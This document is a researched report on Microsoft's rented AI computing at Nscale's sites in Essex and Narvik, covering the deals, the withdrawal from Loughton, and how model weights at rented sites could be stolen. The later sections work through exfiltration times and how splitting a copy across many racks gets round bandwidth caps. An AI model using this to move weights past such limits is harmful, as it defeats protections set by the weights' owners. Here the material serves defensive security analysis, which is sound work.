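# Microsoft as a Tenant in Nscale's Data Centres in Britain and Norway

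## What did Microsoft agree to rent from Nscale, and what remains of it?

Microsoft runs Azure, one of the world's largest cloud services. In September 2025 it agreed to rent capacity for artificial intelligence at two sites from Nscale, a much younger British company. One is a planned data centre at Loughton in Essex, north-east of London. The other is a campus near Narvik, a Norwegian port more than 200 kilometres north of the Arctic Circle. Microsoft enlarged the Norwegian deal in April 2026 and pulled out of the British one in October 2026. By then neither site had gone into service.

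The machines at such sites run AI models. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Using a model to answer people's requests, which engineers call serving or inference, requires loading the weights onto the machines that produce the answers. If Microsoft serves a model from Narvik, the weights will be in a hall that another company built and operates. How close Nscale's staff could get to them depends on exactly what Microsoft rents. The public information about this comes from company announcements, a notice to the Oslo stock exchange and press reports on Nscale's share prospectus, and the contracts must be much more detailed.

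### The companies

Nscale builds data centres and rents out large clusters of Nvidia chips. It split off from the Australian company Arkon Energy and has used its present name since May 2024, according to *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026). Arkon mined cryptocurrency, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*. The industry calls companies like Nscale neoclouds, to distinguish them from hyperscalers, the few very large general cloud companies such as Microsoft. (Nscale's own publicity also calls Nscale a hyperscaler.) Nscale had 461,000 chips active or under contract on 31 August 2026, but only about 25,000 were active, according to prospectus figures reported in EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). Microsoft and the AI developer Anthropic account for about 85% of the value of its contracts.

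Aker, the third party, is a Norwegian industrial investment company that dates from 1841. It entered the Narvik project through a joint venture with Nscale. It also invested $285 million in cash and land in Nscale for a 9.3% stake, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). Nscale has since absorbed the joint venture, so Aker is now a shareholder in Nscale rather than a partner in the site.

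*The port town in Norway emerging as an AI hub* (Welsch, 2025), Microsoft's published explanation, cites fast-growing demand for AI computing and Narvik's plentiful hydropower, few local users, spare transmission capacity and cool climate. These are reasons to be in Narvik, but they don't explain why Microsoft, which has data centres of its own, rents there from a newcomer instead of building. The better explanation is probably that Nscale has to spend first and wait for its return. As EconoTimes noted, it must acquire the equipment, install it and put it into service before it earns anything from these agreements. Microsoft gets capacity that it can add to Azure for a fixed number of years, without first having to find the site and the grid connection. This explanation is inferred from how the deals are structured, and Welsch does not give it as Microsoft's motive.

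### Three forms of tenancy

In this report, "landlord" means Nscale and "tenant" means Microsoft, whether or not their contract is legally a lease. A company can rent AI computing in someone else's building in three main forms.

Under colocation, the tenant rents space, power and cooling and brings its own machines, while the landlord controls physical access, electricity and the cooling plant. With bare metal, the tenant rents whole physical servers and installs its own software. The landlord owns and repairs the hardware, and often runs the controllers that start and update it. In a managed service, the landlord also runs the operating software, so its administrators have access rights on the machines that do the tenant's work.

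Nscale's line of business does not show which of these Microsoft chose, because the company's entry in the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/009* (2026) covers colocation, computer hardware rental and server administration, among much else.

### Loughton and Narvik, September 2025

The British announcement came first, on 16 September 2025, when Nscale (2025) said that it and Microsoft had "entered a commitment" on its Loughton campus, which it said was to hold the country's largest AI supercomputer. The site would supply 50 megawatts of capacity, expandable to 90. (The industry measures data centres by the power they can supply to their machines, since power is usually what runs short.) It would initially house 23,040 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, due in the first quarter of 2027, to provide Azure services across the United Kingdom. If the chips came in Nvidia's NVL72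 racks, cabinets of linked servers that hold 72 chips each, they would fill exactly 320 racks.

On the same day, Nscale announced Stargate UK, a project with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. That project involved other sites and chips, and Microsoft's commitment at Loughton did not depend on it.

The Narvik deal was announced a day later, in firmer language. Aker (2025) told the Oslo stock exchange that it, Nscale and Microsoft had signed a binding five-year customer agreement worth about $6.2 billion. The agreement secured Microsoft's "access to high-performance AI compute capacity", in stages beginning in 2026. Aker published this as inside information under European market-abuse rules, which gives it more weight than an ordinary press release because a listed company that misleads investors in such a notice answers to a regulator. Aker did not give the number of chips, but it said that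 cash from the agreement would help fund the project's capital spending, which bears on the question of who buys the machines.

On 15 October 2025, Nscale (2025) announced an expanded deal with Microsoft for approximately 200,000 GB300 chips in four countries. The deal again included Loughton and Narvik, and added two new sites.

| Site | GB300 chips | First delivery, as planned in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
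| Texas, United States | about 104,000 | third quarter of 2026 |
| Narvik, Norway | about 52,000 | 2026, in stages |
| Loughton, England | about 23,000 | first quarter of 2027 |
| Sines, Portugal | about 12,600 | first quarter of 2026 |

The four figures add up to about 191,600, so the headline number is rounded up. In August 2026 SiliconANGLE reported 300,000 such chips for Microsoft in four locations, under a contract reportedly worth $14 billion. That chip count does not match Nscale's. In November 2026, more than a year after publishing its October announcement, Nscale removed from it a statement that Microsoft held an option on a second phase in Texas.

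Microsoft could pay Nscale up to about $43.8 billion through December 2033 under all their deals, according to EconoTimes' account of the prospectus. The prospectus dates from September 2026, before Microsoft left Loughton.

### The April 2026 addition at Narvik

Nscale and Aker first had OpenAI in mind as the customer for Narvik, not Microsoft. In July 2025 they presented the campus as Stargate Norway, a project with OpenAI, and Nscale said it was aiming for 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Press reports at the time described OpenAI as the anchor customer.

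On 14 April 2026 Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft would take more than 30,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips at Narvik in 2027. It described the campus as a 230-megawatt site under Nscale's sole management. The following day, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that the capacity had initially been meant for OpenAI, which held talks with Nscale but did not conclude an agreement. Despite the headline, Microsoft therefore did not take over a contract from OpenAI. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, still named OpenAI as Narvik's customer in September 2026.

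It is less clear whether the 30,000 Rubin chips add to the 52,000 GB300 chips or replace some of them. In its April announcement, Nscale described adding chips and expanding the previous deal. Bloomberg likewise reported 30,000 additional chips, building on the $6.2 billion commitment. On a plain reading, the total is more than 80,000 chips.

Nscale had meant to complete the campus by the end of 2026, but moved the date back to install Rubin chips. *Nscale raises $790m for AI datacentre buildout in Norway*, in National Technology News, quotes a spokesperson calling this a "deliberate decision made jointly with Microsoft". The delay also suggests that the Rubin chips are not simply a second batch, because Nscale would have had less reason to hold up the first batch if it were only adding another.

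The power supply supports the same conclusion. Loughton's figures work out at roughly 2.2 kilowatts of site capacity per GB300 chip, and at that rate 52,000 chips would need about 113 megawatts. Nscale has secured financing for a 108-megawatt data centre at Narvik, according to *Latham Advises on Nscale USD790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026), published by Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised on the financing. A further 115 megawatts depends on an extension that the banks have not committed to, as Nscale (2026) said in May. The full 230-megawatt campus might therefore hold both orders, but the part financed so far could not.

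In August 2026, before the large Anthropic contract, The Next Web put Nscale's company-wide total of active and contracted chips at nearly 289,000, of which 194,000 were Rubin. That leaves about 95,000 of every other type, fewer than the GB300 chips once planned for Texas alone. Unless the two counts measure different things, Nscale and Microsoft have converted or dropped a large part of the October 2025 order. Narvik's 52,000 chips could well be among those affected, but Nscale has not announced whether they are. It is safest to say that Microsoft has a binding five-year agreement at Narvik, since enlarged, and that the 30,000 Rubin chips are the part whose delivery Nscale has most recently confirmed.

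### What is running at Narvik

The site is probably not operating yet. The contractor Hent has signed for three buildings with a combined capacity of 100 megawatts, 25 in one and 75 across the other two. Fenstad reported this at the start of September 2026, citing a stock exchange notice from Hent's owner, Sentia. Building work had begun and was due to finish in 2027. A month earlier, Mehammer (2026), in *Nscale kjøper amerikansk KI-selskap*, had also written that the site would go into operation in 2027.

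Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026), an entry in the research group's directory of large data centres, conflicts with the contractor's timetable. In late August it listed the site as under construction but projected 92 megawatts of computing equipment there in the last quarter of 2026. Epoch AI works from satellite images, chip availability and company disclosures, which is a sensible way to estimate what companies won't say. But the contractor's timetable deserves more weight because it is more recent and comes from those doing the work.

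Nscale has formed a company with the local power firm Nordkraft to run the Narvik site's facilities. The Energy Mag's *Nscale, Nordkraft Form Venture to Run Narvik AI Data Center* (2026) reported that this company, not the data centre, would begin operations in 2026. In October, several outlets reported that Nscale's Norwegian site was six months late, and *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre weeks before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) added that only 6.4 of a planned 30 megawatts was running at its "flagship" there. These reports refer to Glomfjord, not Narvik. Glomfjord is a separate site further south, which Nscale is developing for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. EconoTimes and ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* (2026) both identify Glomfjord by name, and the ServerNews article lists a transformer fire and leaks in the cooling system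 among the causes of delay.

In late September 2026 Norway's energy regulator, NVE, warned Nscale of a coercive fine over its Narvik site. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026), NVE believes the company began building without submitting a required analysis of how others might use the site's waste heat.

### The withdrawal from Loughton

The Loughton site had problems well before Microsoft left. Its opening slipped from the first quarter of 2027 to the second after it emerged that Nscale had not applied for planning permission. National Technology News reported that the company applied only when *The Guardian* started asking. The electricity supply was a more serious problem than the three-month delay. By July 2026 it was clear that the grid could not connect the site in time for the planned opening, and the authorities told Nscale not to expect a supply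 until the 2030s.

On 18 October 2026 news spread of a *Telegraph* report that Microsoft had pulled out. Microsoft did not comment to the paper, but confirmed the withdrawal a day later, according to an AFP report published by Deccan Chronicle as *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). Nscale said it remained committed to Loughton and was looking at other power sources and British locations. Its spokesman blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue" and said that the relationship with Microsoft was strong and Nscale's other contracts were unaffected.

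The *Telegraph*, which first reported Microsoft's exit, did not say why the company had left, as Dina pointed out, and Reuters identified no reason either, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026). Within days, however, *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026) presented concerns over power as the reason, and *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) did the same two days later.

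The inference is strong, because a customer that expected chips in early 2027 had little use for a building without adequate power until the next decade, when the GB300 would be several generations old. Nscale's spokesman came close to making the connection himself. But he was speaking for the landlord, which was about to sell shares and had good reason to prefer a regional grid problem to a customer's loss of confidence as the explanation. Power is probably the cause, but neither the *Telegraph* nor Reuters got that explanation from Microsoft.

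It is also unclear what legal basis Microsoft had for leaving. Nscale's customer contracts set delivery milestones, with penalties for delay, and Anthropic may end part of its agreement if Nscale misses a deadline. A similar right for Microsoft at Loughton would explain a clean exit, as would a looser undertaking. The September 2025 announcement called Loughton a "commitment", whereas Aker's notice on Narvik a day later used the word "binding". No documents support either explanation.

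In early November Aker's chief executive described the loss as that of a "minor contract", in remarks meant to reassure investors before the share listing, according to Tech.eu's *Microsoft "minor contract" loss, says Nscale key investor* (2026). Aker's stake in Nscale gives him an interest in saying so, but there is some support for his description. Loughton's 23,000 chips made up about 12% of those in the October 2025 deal, and Nscale has signed much larger contracts since. The loss is serious for the Loughton site, because Microsoft was its only publicly announced customer.

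### Who owns the chips

The evidence suggests that Nscale buys the chips at both sites and supplies Microsoft with computing, although none of it is a clause from the contracts. If Microsoft bought the chips and Nscale only housed them, Nscale would be supplying a building, an arrangement called colocation.

In September 2025 Nscale said that it would itself deploy up to 58,640 chips in Britain. That total is the sum of the 4,600 it planned for an Nvidia cloud service, the 31,000 that OpenAI might eventually take and the 23,040 for Microsoft at Loughton. Nscale was therefore counting Microsoft's chips among those it would install, though it would not necessarily own the chips it deployed.

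Nscale's financing also suggests that it generally owns the chips it runs. In February 2026 Nscale (2026) announced a $1.4 billion loan secured on the chips, and a company cannot ordinarily pledge machines that belong to its customer. The loan was to buy equipment and deliver service under multiple contracts, with deployments across Europe. The announcement named no site, so it does not establish who owns the chips in Narvik. For that site, Epoch AI lists Nscale as the "likely" owner of the chips and Microsoft as the "likely" user.

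The $6.2 billion figure also makes sense as the price of computing, chips included. Spread over 52,000 chips and five years, it comes to almost $24,000 per chip per year, or around $2.70 an hour. Nscale's committed financing for the 108-megawatt data centre is $790 million. The building may well cost more than the loan, but Microsoft seems unlikely to pay nearly eight times the loan for five years of space, power and cooling alone.

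The wording of the deals also suggests that Microsoft is renting compute services rather than property. Aker described the Narvik deal as a customer agreement for access to compute capacity, and Nscale said in October 2025 that it would deliver "infrastructure services" to Microsoft in Texas and Portugal. The two companies seem willing to mention a property lease when a deal includes one. AAP reported that their March 2026 plan for a campus in West Virginia combines a multi-year term of "compute services" with a long-term data centre lease. No such lease appears in the announcements for Loughton or Narvik.

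At Narvik, Microsoft is most likely renting Nscale's machines inside Nscale's building, and it had agreed to do the same at Loughton. This makes colocation unlikely and leaves bare metal or a managed service. In September 2025 Nscale's chief executive, Josh Payne, spoke of bringing together data centres, chips and "orchestration", the software that distributes work across a cluster. That would suggest a managed service if he was describing what Microsoft had bought, but he may only have been describing what Nscale sells. Microsoft has its own cloud software and intends to offer the Narvik capacity as part of Azure, which would be easier on bare servers. Bare metal is therefore more likely, though the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence about who owns the chips.

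## Which model weights could be served there, and what would theft involve?

Microsoft has probably never loaded a model at either site, as neither seems to have opened. This section therefore covers which weights Microsoft is likely to put at Narvik and which it might have put at Loughton.

### What the companies have said about the work

Neither Microsoft nor Nscale has named a model for either site. For Loughton, Nscale mentioned only Azure services. For Narvik, Welsch described AI and cloud services for Scandinavia and the rest of Europe, and quoted the Microsoft executive Jon Tinter promising customers "the latest and most advanced AI services from Microsoft". In Nscale's April 2026 announcement that the deal had grown, Tinter referred to "the next generation of AI workloads".

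Those phrases could cover almost anything. They suggest serving more than training, because they concern customers in the surrounding countries, and a company can train a model far from its users. But they don't rule out training. Nscale advertises its clusters for both uses, and Microsoft describes its own GB300 clusters as suitable for both. The difference matters for security because a site that serves a model holds a finished product that the public can already query, while a site that trains one holds unreleased weights, including copies saved during training.

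OpenAI is the developer with secret weights most closely linked to Narvik. After OpenAI's own talks with Nscale failed, a spokesperson said that the company would work with Microsoft "to access compute in Norway", according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* OpenAI had wanted about half of the site's capacity, a source told CNBC, as Quartz (2026) reported. Going through Microsoft lets OpenAI use money it has already committed under a $250 billion contract with Azure. OpenAI may become a user of the site this way without having a contract with Nscale, which probably explains why Fenstad still called it a customer at Narvik in September 2026. OpenAI has not said whether it would use the site to serve ChatGPT, train models or do research.

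### The models Azure offers

Microsoft sells access to AI models through its Foundry catalogue, which it says has more than 11,000 models. The great majority have open weights that anyone can download, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing them from a data centre. The table covers the main families.

| Models on Azure | Are the weights secret? | Public link to Narvik or Loughton |
|---|---|---|
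| OpenAI's GPT models | Yes, except the gpt-oss models | OpenAI plans to use computing at Narvik through Microsoft |
| Anthropic's Claude | Yes | None |
| Microsoft's Phi | No | None |
| Microsoft's MAI | Some are, including MAI-1-preview | None beyond Microsoft's tenancy |
| Meta's Llama, DeepSeek | No | None |
| Mistral, Cohere, xAI | Some are | None |

Even the OpenAI entry covers only a plan for computing capacity and does not show that any particular weights will go to Narvik. OpenAI's weights are still the secret ones most likely to end up there, because Microsoft sells and supports OpenAI's models itself as part of Azure, and OpenAI has said it wants the capacity.

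Customers can use Claude through Foundry hosted either on Azure or by Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. In the Azure version, the model runs on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra systems, the generation that includes the GB300, and Anthropic operates the inference, according to Microsoft. If Microsoft used Narvik for this service, Nscale would run the site, Microsoft would run the cloud and Anthropic would serve the model.

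A customer using Claude through Microsoft might never know which data centre runs it. Microsoft offers a "global" option and a United States zone for Claude, but had no European zone in July 2026, according to InfoQ (2026). The article quotes a practitioner who found that the service had an address in Sweden while "inference can happen anywhere". The global option would allow Microsoft to use Narvik, though there is no evidence that it intends to. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a six-year agreement for Anthropic to rent directly from Nscale, but that capacity is in West Virginia. The agreement suggests that Anthropic accepts Nscale as a landlord, but doesn't show where Azure runs Claude.

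### From storage to chip

Cloud companies normally store weights as encrypted files and keep the keys in a separate service. Someone who copies such a file without its key can't use it. The file usually stays encrypted while it crosses the network to the server that will run the model.

The server then requests the key and, if the key service approves, decrypts the file into its own memory. The weights normally first become readable at this point. Software with sufficient rights on the server, or an attacker who gains those rights, can copy them from memory. Some systems also keep a copy on the server's local drive so that the model can restart quickly. The security of that copy depends on the drive's own encryption.

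The weights then move from server memory to the memory of the AI chips. A large model usually occupies several chips, each holding part of the weights. The chips read the weights repeatedly as they produce an answer, and ordinary chips need them unencrypted to do the arithmetic. The weights stay in chip memory for as long as the service runs, which may be weeks. So even if the owner encrypts the model in storage and in transit, it is exposed while the service runs unless the hardware protects it during processing.

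The two main ways to steal the weights are therefore to take an encrypted copy and obtain the key, or to read them from a running machine and get them out of the building. Stealing a rack would be of limited use because chip memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off.

### How large the weights are, and how many copies there may be

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the size of their main models, so any calculation of how much storage they take up must assume a size. A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, would take up 0.5 terabytes if each parameter were stored in 4 bits (half a byte), a common way to make serving cheaper. At 8 bits per parameter it would take up 1 terabyte, and at 16 bits, 2 terabytes.

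A small portable drive can hold any of these. One GB300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a rack of 72 has about 20.7 terabytes. The example model would fill roughly a fortieth of that. Its weights would just fit on two chips, but a real service also needs a good deal of memory for the conversations it is handling.

Microsoft says a GB300 rack's computing load is up to about 136 kilowatts. At 72 chips to a rack, Loughton's 23,040 chips would have filled 320 racks and drawn up to about 44 megawatts, which fits within the 50 megawatts planned for the site. At Narvik, the 52,000 GB300 chips in the 2025 plan would fill about 722 racks. The 30,000 Rubin chips, the firmer part of the order, would fill about 417 if they also come 72 to a rack.

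If Microsoft gave a whole site to the example model and kept one copy in each rack, there would be 320 copies at Loughton and between 417 and 722 at Narvik, depending on the chips. With one copy for every eight chips, Loughton would have 2,880. These figures are for a very popular model and aren't a forecast, since Microsoft would more likely divide a site among many models. Still, one campus could easily hold hundreds of readable copies of a widely served model, and a thief would need to steal only one of them.

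This is hard to reconcile with the usual advice to keep weights in few places. In a report on protecting the know-how behind AI, the American research institute RAND contrasts such knowledge with weights, which a developer can centralise and secure. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker expected developers to move weights off researchers' laptops and keep them only in data centres. That limits the kinds of place that hold weights, but the number of copies inside data centres still grows with demand.

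### How long a copy would take to leave

Half a terabyte is 4 trillion bits. Dividing that by a connection's speed in bits per second gives the minimum time needed to send a full copy over it.

| Sustained speed | Time for 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 46 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 4.6 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 11 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 67 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 7 minutes |
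| 100 gigabits per second | 40 seconds |
| 800 gigabits per second | 5 seconds |

The last row is the speed at which Nvidia's network equipment connects a single GB300 chip to other racks. Copying a model within the cluster is almost instant at that speed, so the useful limit is on traffic that leaves the cluster.

Such limits work because a model's weights are much larger than the answers it sends. Suppose a rack produces 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and each takes four bytes to send. Its answers then need only 3.2 megabits per second. The operator could cap outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second without disturbing customers, and a thief who used the entire allowance would still need more than four days to copy the weights. Throughout that time the rack would be sending three times its normal traffic and customers would be getting no answers, so a thief who wanted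 to stay hidden would have to copy the weights more slowly.

Having hundreds of copies weakens this defence. An attacker who controlled all 320 racks of a site like Loughton could take a different slice of the weights from each. At 1 megabit per second per rack, the whole model could be copied out in about three and a half hours. The operator would need a second limit at the boundary of the site, which is harder to set tightly. In this example the ordinary answers from 320 racks add up to about 1 gigabit per second, and a site that produces images or video would need far more. Even a boundary limit only 10% above normal traffic would leave 100 megabits per second spare, and an attacker could use that to move the model in 11 hours.

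So the limits mostly delay theft. They help if somebody is watching the traffic and can cut the connection within hours, and if the attacker cannot change the limits. They do not stop someone from copying the weights onto a portable drive, or a customer from training an imitation of the model on its answers.

### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used scale for this kind of protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND paper by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The paper identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking weights and estimates which attackers could carry out each, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the paper. It then defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker.

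| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
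| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Rented data centres complicate SL3, the level that deals with insiders, because some of the people with access to the machines don't work for the developer. An Nscale technician at Narvik might get closer to the machines than almost anyone at OpenAI, yet OpenAI could not vet, train or dismiss the technician as it can its own employees. A state agency that recruited the technician would combine the resources of an SL4 or SL5 attacker with access that most outside attackers have to break in to get.

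A developer's weights are only as secure as the least protected site that holds them. If its headquarters meets SL4 but a rented hall with the same weights meets only SL2, a thief would probably target the hall. Nevo and colleagues included physical limits on bandwidth between the weights and the outside world among the measures needed for SL5. A model owner that wanted SL5 at Narvik would need those limits there as well as in its own buildings.

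### What the developers have promised

By 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft had all published security standards for their most capable models. This section describes the 2025 versions, but Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so some terms may have changed.

Anthropic's security policy was the most explicit about other companies' premises. Anthropic activated its "ASL-3" standard in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, and reported more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing bandwidth. The standard was meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and most insiders. It excluded states that single out Anthropic for attack and the most sophisticated insiders, so it resembled SL3 more than SL4. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the standard, also required the company to document how its models would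 meet it in a partner's environment with different safeguards. On paper that requirement covers Azure, but it is less clear whether it also covers the company from which Azure rents the building. The requirement is also for documentation, which is weaker than a requirement to allow outside inspection.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required the company to put matching security controls in place before releasing a model that had reached the "High" level of capability in a dangerous field such as biology. Because the requirement depended on the model's capability and not on the building, it seems to have applied in rented data centres too.

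Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, took a similar approach to Microsoft's own advanced models. It called for protecting high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, which is close to the language of SL3, and for tightly restricting who can access the weights. Read the same way, the framework would also apply to Narvik.

None of the three documents mentions Nscale, and a developer's promise about its own conduct does not bind its landlord, so an Nscale technician has no duties to OpenAI or Anthropic under these policies. Where Microsoft is the intermediary between Nscale and the model owner, any such duty has to come through Microsoft's contract with Nscale.

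## What do contracts of this kind say about who secures what?

Nscale filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 18 September 2026, ahead of its planned share sale. The statement includes the terms of its largest customer contracts, according to Rijo. Microsoft's terms should feature prominently, since Microsoft provided about 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, according to 金融界's *1034亿美元合同，微软(MSFT.US)和Anthropic合计占85%* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site.

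Press accounts of the filing mostly cover money and delivery dates. They leave out whether Microsoft rents bare servers or a managed service, how it tests and accepts finished capacity, on what grounds it can terminate the contract, what security it can demand and how much Nscale would owe after a breach. 金融界 noted that Nscale withheld the name of the customer behind 52% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Only $2.6 billion of Nscale's $103.4 billion in contracts was active at the end of August, so it has yet to perform most of whatever security duties it has accepted.

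Prepayment may affect security, because a tenant that has already paid has less money to withhold if the landlord's security falls short. IREN, another neocloud, is building capacity for Microsoft in Texas under a five-year contract, with 20% paid in advance. Aker has said that cash from the Narvik agreement would help fund the project's capital spending, which may suggest prepayment there too but doesn't establish it.

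### Two published contracts

The American neocloud CoreWeave has published two of its large customer contracts, which show in much more detail how a landlord and a tenant can divide the work. CoreWeave also rents to Microsoft, which provided about 67% of its revenue in 2025, according to 金融界. But both contracts are with other customers, and they don't prove what Nscale agreed to.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, covers bare-metal servers. Its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, from December 2023, covers a wider range of services, including some in which CoreWeave runs part of the software. If Microsoft rents bare-metal servers at Narvik, as seems more likely, the OpenAI contract is the closer comparison.

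Each contract has an exhibit on security standards, but the public copies give only its title. Such an exhibit would normally contain any detailed rules on guards, cameras or background checks. CoreWeave also removed some deadlines and sums from the main text, including every liability cap.

| Subject | CoreWeave and OpenAI | CoreWeave and Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Security standard | As strict as CoreWeave's protection of its own data, and no weaker than industry standards | Industry practice, including encryption in storage and transit |
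| CoreWeave's access to customer data | Only where the law requires it, with notice beforehand | Where the service or the law requires it |
| Customer's software and accounts | OpenAI secures its own software and data | Meta secures its accounts and passwords |
| Checks by the customer | OpenAI may test CoreWeave's systems and ask about its standards | Meta may ask about security practices, and restrict access to its data if CoreWeave doesn't cooperate |
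| Notice of an incident | Without undue delay, by a deadline removed from the public copy | Immediately, by a deadline removed from the public copy |
| Subcontractors | OpenAI must approve them for core work, unless they are CoreWeave affiliates | Meta must approve them for any of the work |
| Deletion | CoreWeave must follow a "zero retention policy" | CoreWeave deletes data on request after the contract ends, following a recovery period |
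| Liability for security failures | A separate cap, with an exception for breaches of confidentiality | A separate cap, which applies even if the stolen data was confidential |

### Where the landlord's responsibility stops

Under its contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave must protect its equipment and infrastructure and watch for electronic and physical break-ins. OpenAI is "solely responsible" for securing the software and data it puts on the servers, except where CoreWeave or a subcontractor causes an incident by breaching the security standards.

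Under that division, the file containing the model weights is part of OpenAI's environment, while the memory that holds it is part of CoreWeave's equipment. To recover its losses from a theft under this clause, OpenAI would have to show that CoreWeave or its subcontractor had broken one of the standards, not just that the theft took place in CoreWeave's building. CoreWeave would hold much of the evidence, such as door records and equipment logs, so its duty to preserve records after an incident and cooperate with OpenAI's investigation is important.

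The OpenAI contract is also stricter about what CoreWeave's staff may do with customer data. It gives them no general permission to look at the data for maintenance, whereas the Meta contract allows access "as necessary to provide the Services". The services probably differ in type, since a landlord that runs some of the tenant's software will sometimes have to look inside it. Both clauses are promises about conduct, so they don't show what a technician or administrator could access.

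CoreWeave's stricter contract with OpenAI might slow the response to a theft. Limits on outgoing traffic only delay a theft, so somebody still has to cut the connection. The Meta contract lets CoreWeave suspend service at its own discretion to protect the security of its network or hardware. The OpenAI contract allows suspension only for a few listed reasons, such as a court order, agreed maintenance or a request from OpenAI under the security standards. A CoreWeave engineer who saw a model being copied out of the data centre at night might therefore have to reach OpenAI before shutting the servers off. OpenAI presumably accepted this because it worried more about losing service than about a theft that only CoreWeave would notice. The missing exhibit may contain an emergency procedure.

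CoreWeave also agreed to collect less information about what OpenAI does on the machines. It may gather performance figures and monitor security events, but the resulting statistics must not reveal customer data. This protects OpenAI from prying by CoreWeave, but it also leaves OpenAI with more of the job of spotting unusual behaviour inside its own software.

If OpenAI wants tighter security than the agreed standards, the contract treats this as a request for a new feature. CoreWeave must provide the feature unless it is technologically or commercially impracticable, and OpenAI pays the cost plus a margin. Meta's position is weaker because CoreWeave may choose whether to grant its requests. Under terms like these, a model owner that wanted the physical bandwidth limits RAND associates with SL5 could not assume that the rent covered them, and would be better placed if it negotiated them before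 the landlord designed the halls.

Neither contract's main text gives the customer a general right to inspect the building. OpenAI is allowed to try to break into CoreWeave's systems if it takes reasonable care and hands over the results. This is a more demanding check than reading a certificate, but it may still miss poor supervision of repair staff or an unlocked door.

### Leaving a site

These contracts also suggest how Microsoft could have left Loughton without a dispute. Both excuse delays caused by events outside the landlord's control and let the customer leave if the delay lasts long enough. CoreWeave's contract with Meta lists a "regional shortage of adequate power" among such events, which resembles Nscale's description of a London-wide grid problem. If that shortage lasted long enough, Meta could terminate without cost and recover its prepaid fees, and CoreWeave would not be liable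 for the delay.

OpenAI can cancel an affected order after 30 consecutive days. Its clause covers electrical outages only if they were unforeseeable, so a missing grid connection might not qualify if the landlord should have known about it when signing. Terms like Meta's would explain Microsoft's exit from Loughton, but other explanations are possible.

Microsoft probably had no weights to delete at Loughton, but it would have some at Narvik after several years of service. CoreWeave must remove OpenAI's technology and confidential information from servers before it sells the servers or gives them to another customer. Meta has to ask for its data to be deleted when the contract ends, and the data may remain for a recovery period whose length CoreWeave redacted from the public copy. A recovery period helps a customer that deletes something by mistake, but it only prolongs the exposure of secret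 weights.

### Microsoft's rules for suppliers

Microsoft's standard rules for suppliers that handle sensitive information are called the Supplier Data Protection Requirements, and it revises them regularly. In 2025, suppliers that handled personal data or "Microsoft Confidential Data" had to confirm each year that they complied, and Microsoft could ask some of them for an independent assessment. The rules included security controls, incident reporting, control of subcontractors, and the return or destruction of data when the work ended.

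The definition of Microsoft Confidential Data depended mainly on whether exposing or altering the information could cause Microsoft significant financial or reputational loss. Its examples included the company's software products. The secret weights of Microsoft's own MAI models would almost certainly qualify, but open weights such as Phi's would not.

OpenAI's weights are a harder case because they belong to another company. They should still qualify, since Microsoft sells OpenAI's models and would suffer if someone stole the weights from a site it had chosen. Nscale could object that the examples in the definition are Microsoft's own products and documents, but the definition is not limited to things Microsoft owns. Claude's weights are even less certain to qualify. If Anthropic ran the model and kept control of the weights, a theft would directly harm Anthropic, though it would also damage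 Microsoft's reputation as a host.

Even if the weights count as confidential data, Nscale may not count as handling them. A supplier that stores data normally counts as handling it. But on bare metal, Microsoft's software would store the weights on drives that Nscale owns, perhaps encrypted with keys that Nscale never receives. Nscale could argue that it rents out machines and processes nothing on them. Microsoft could reply that the company maintaining the drives and memory can affect the data even if it is not supposed to read them.

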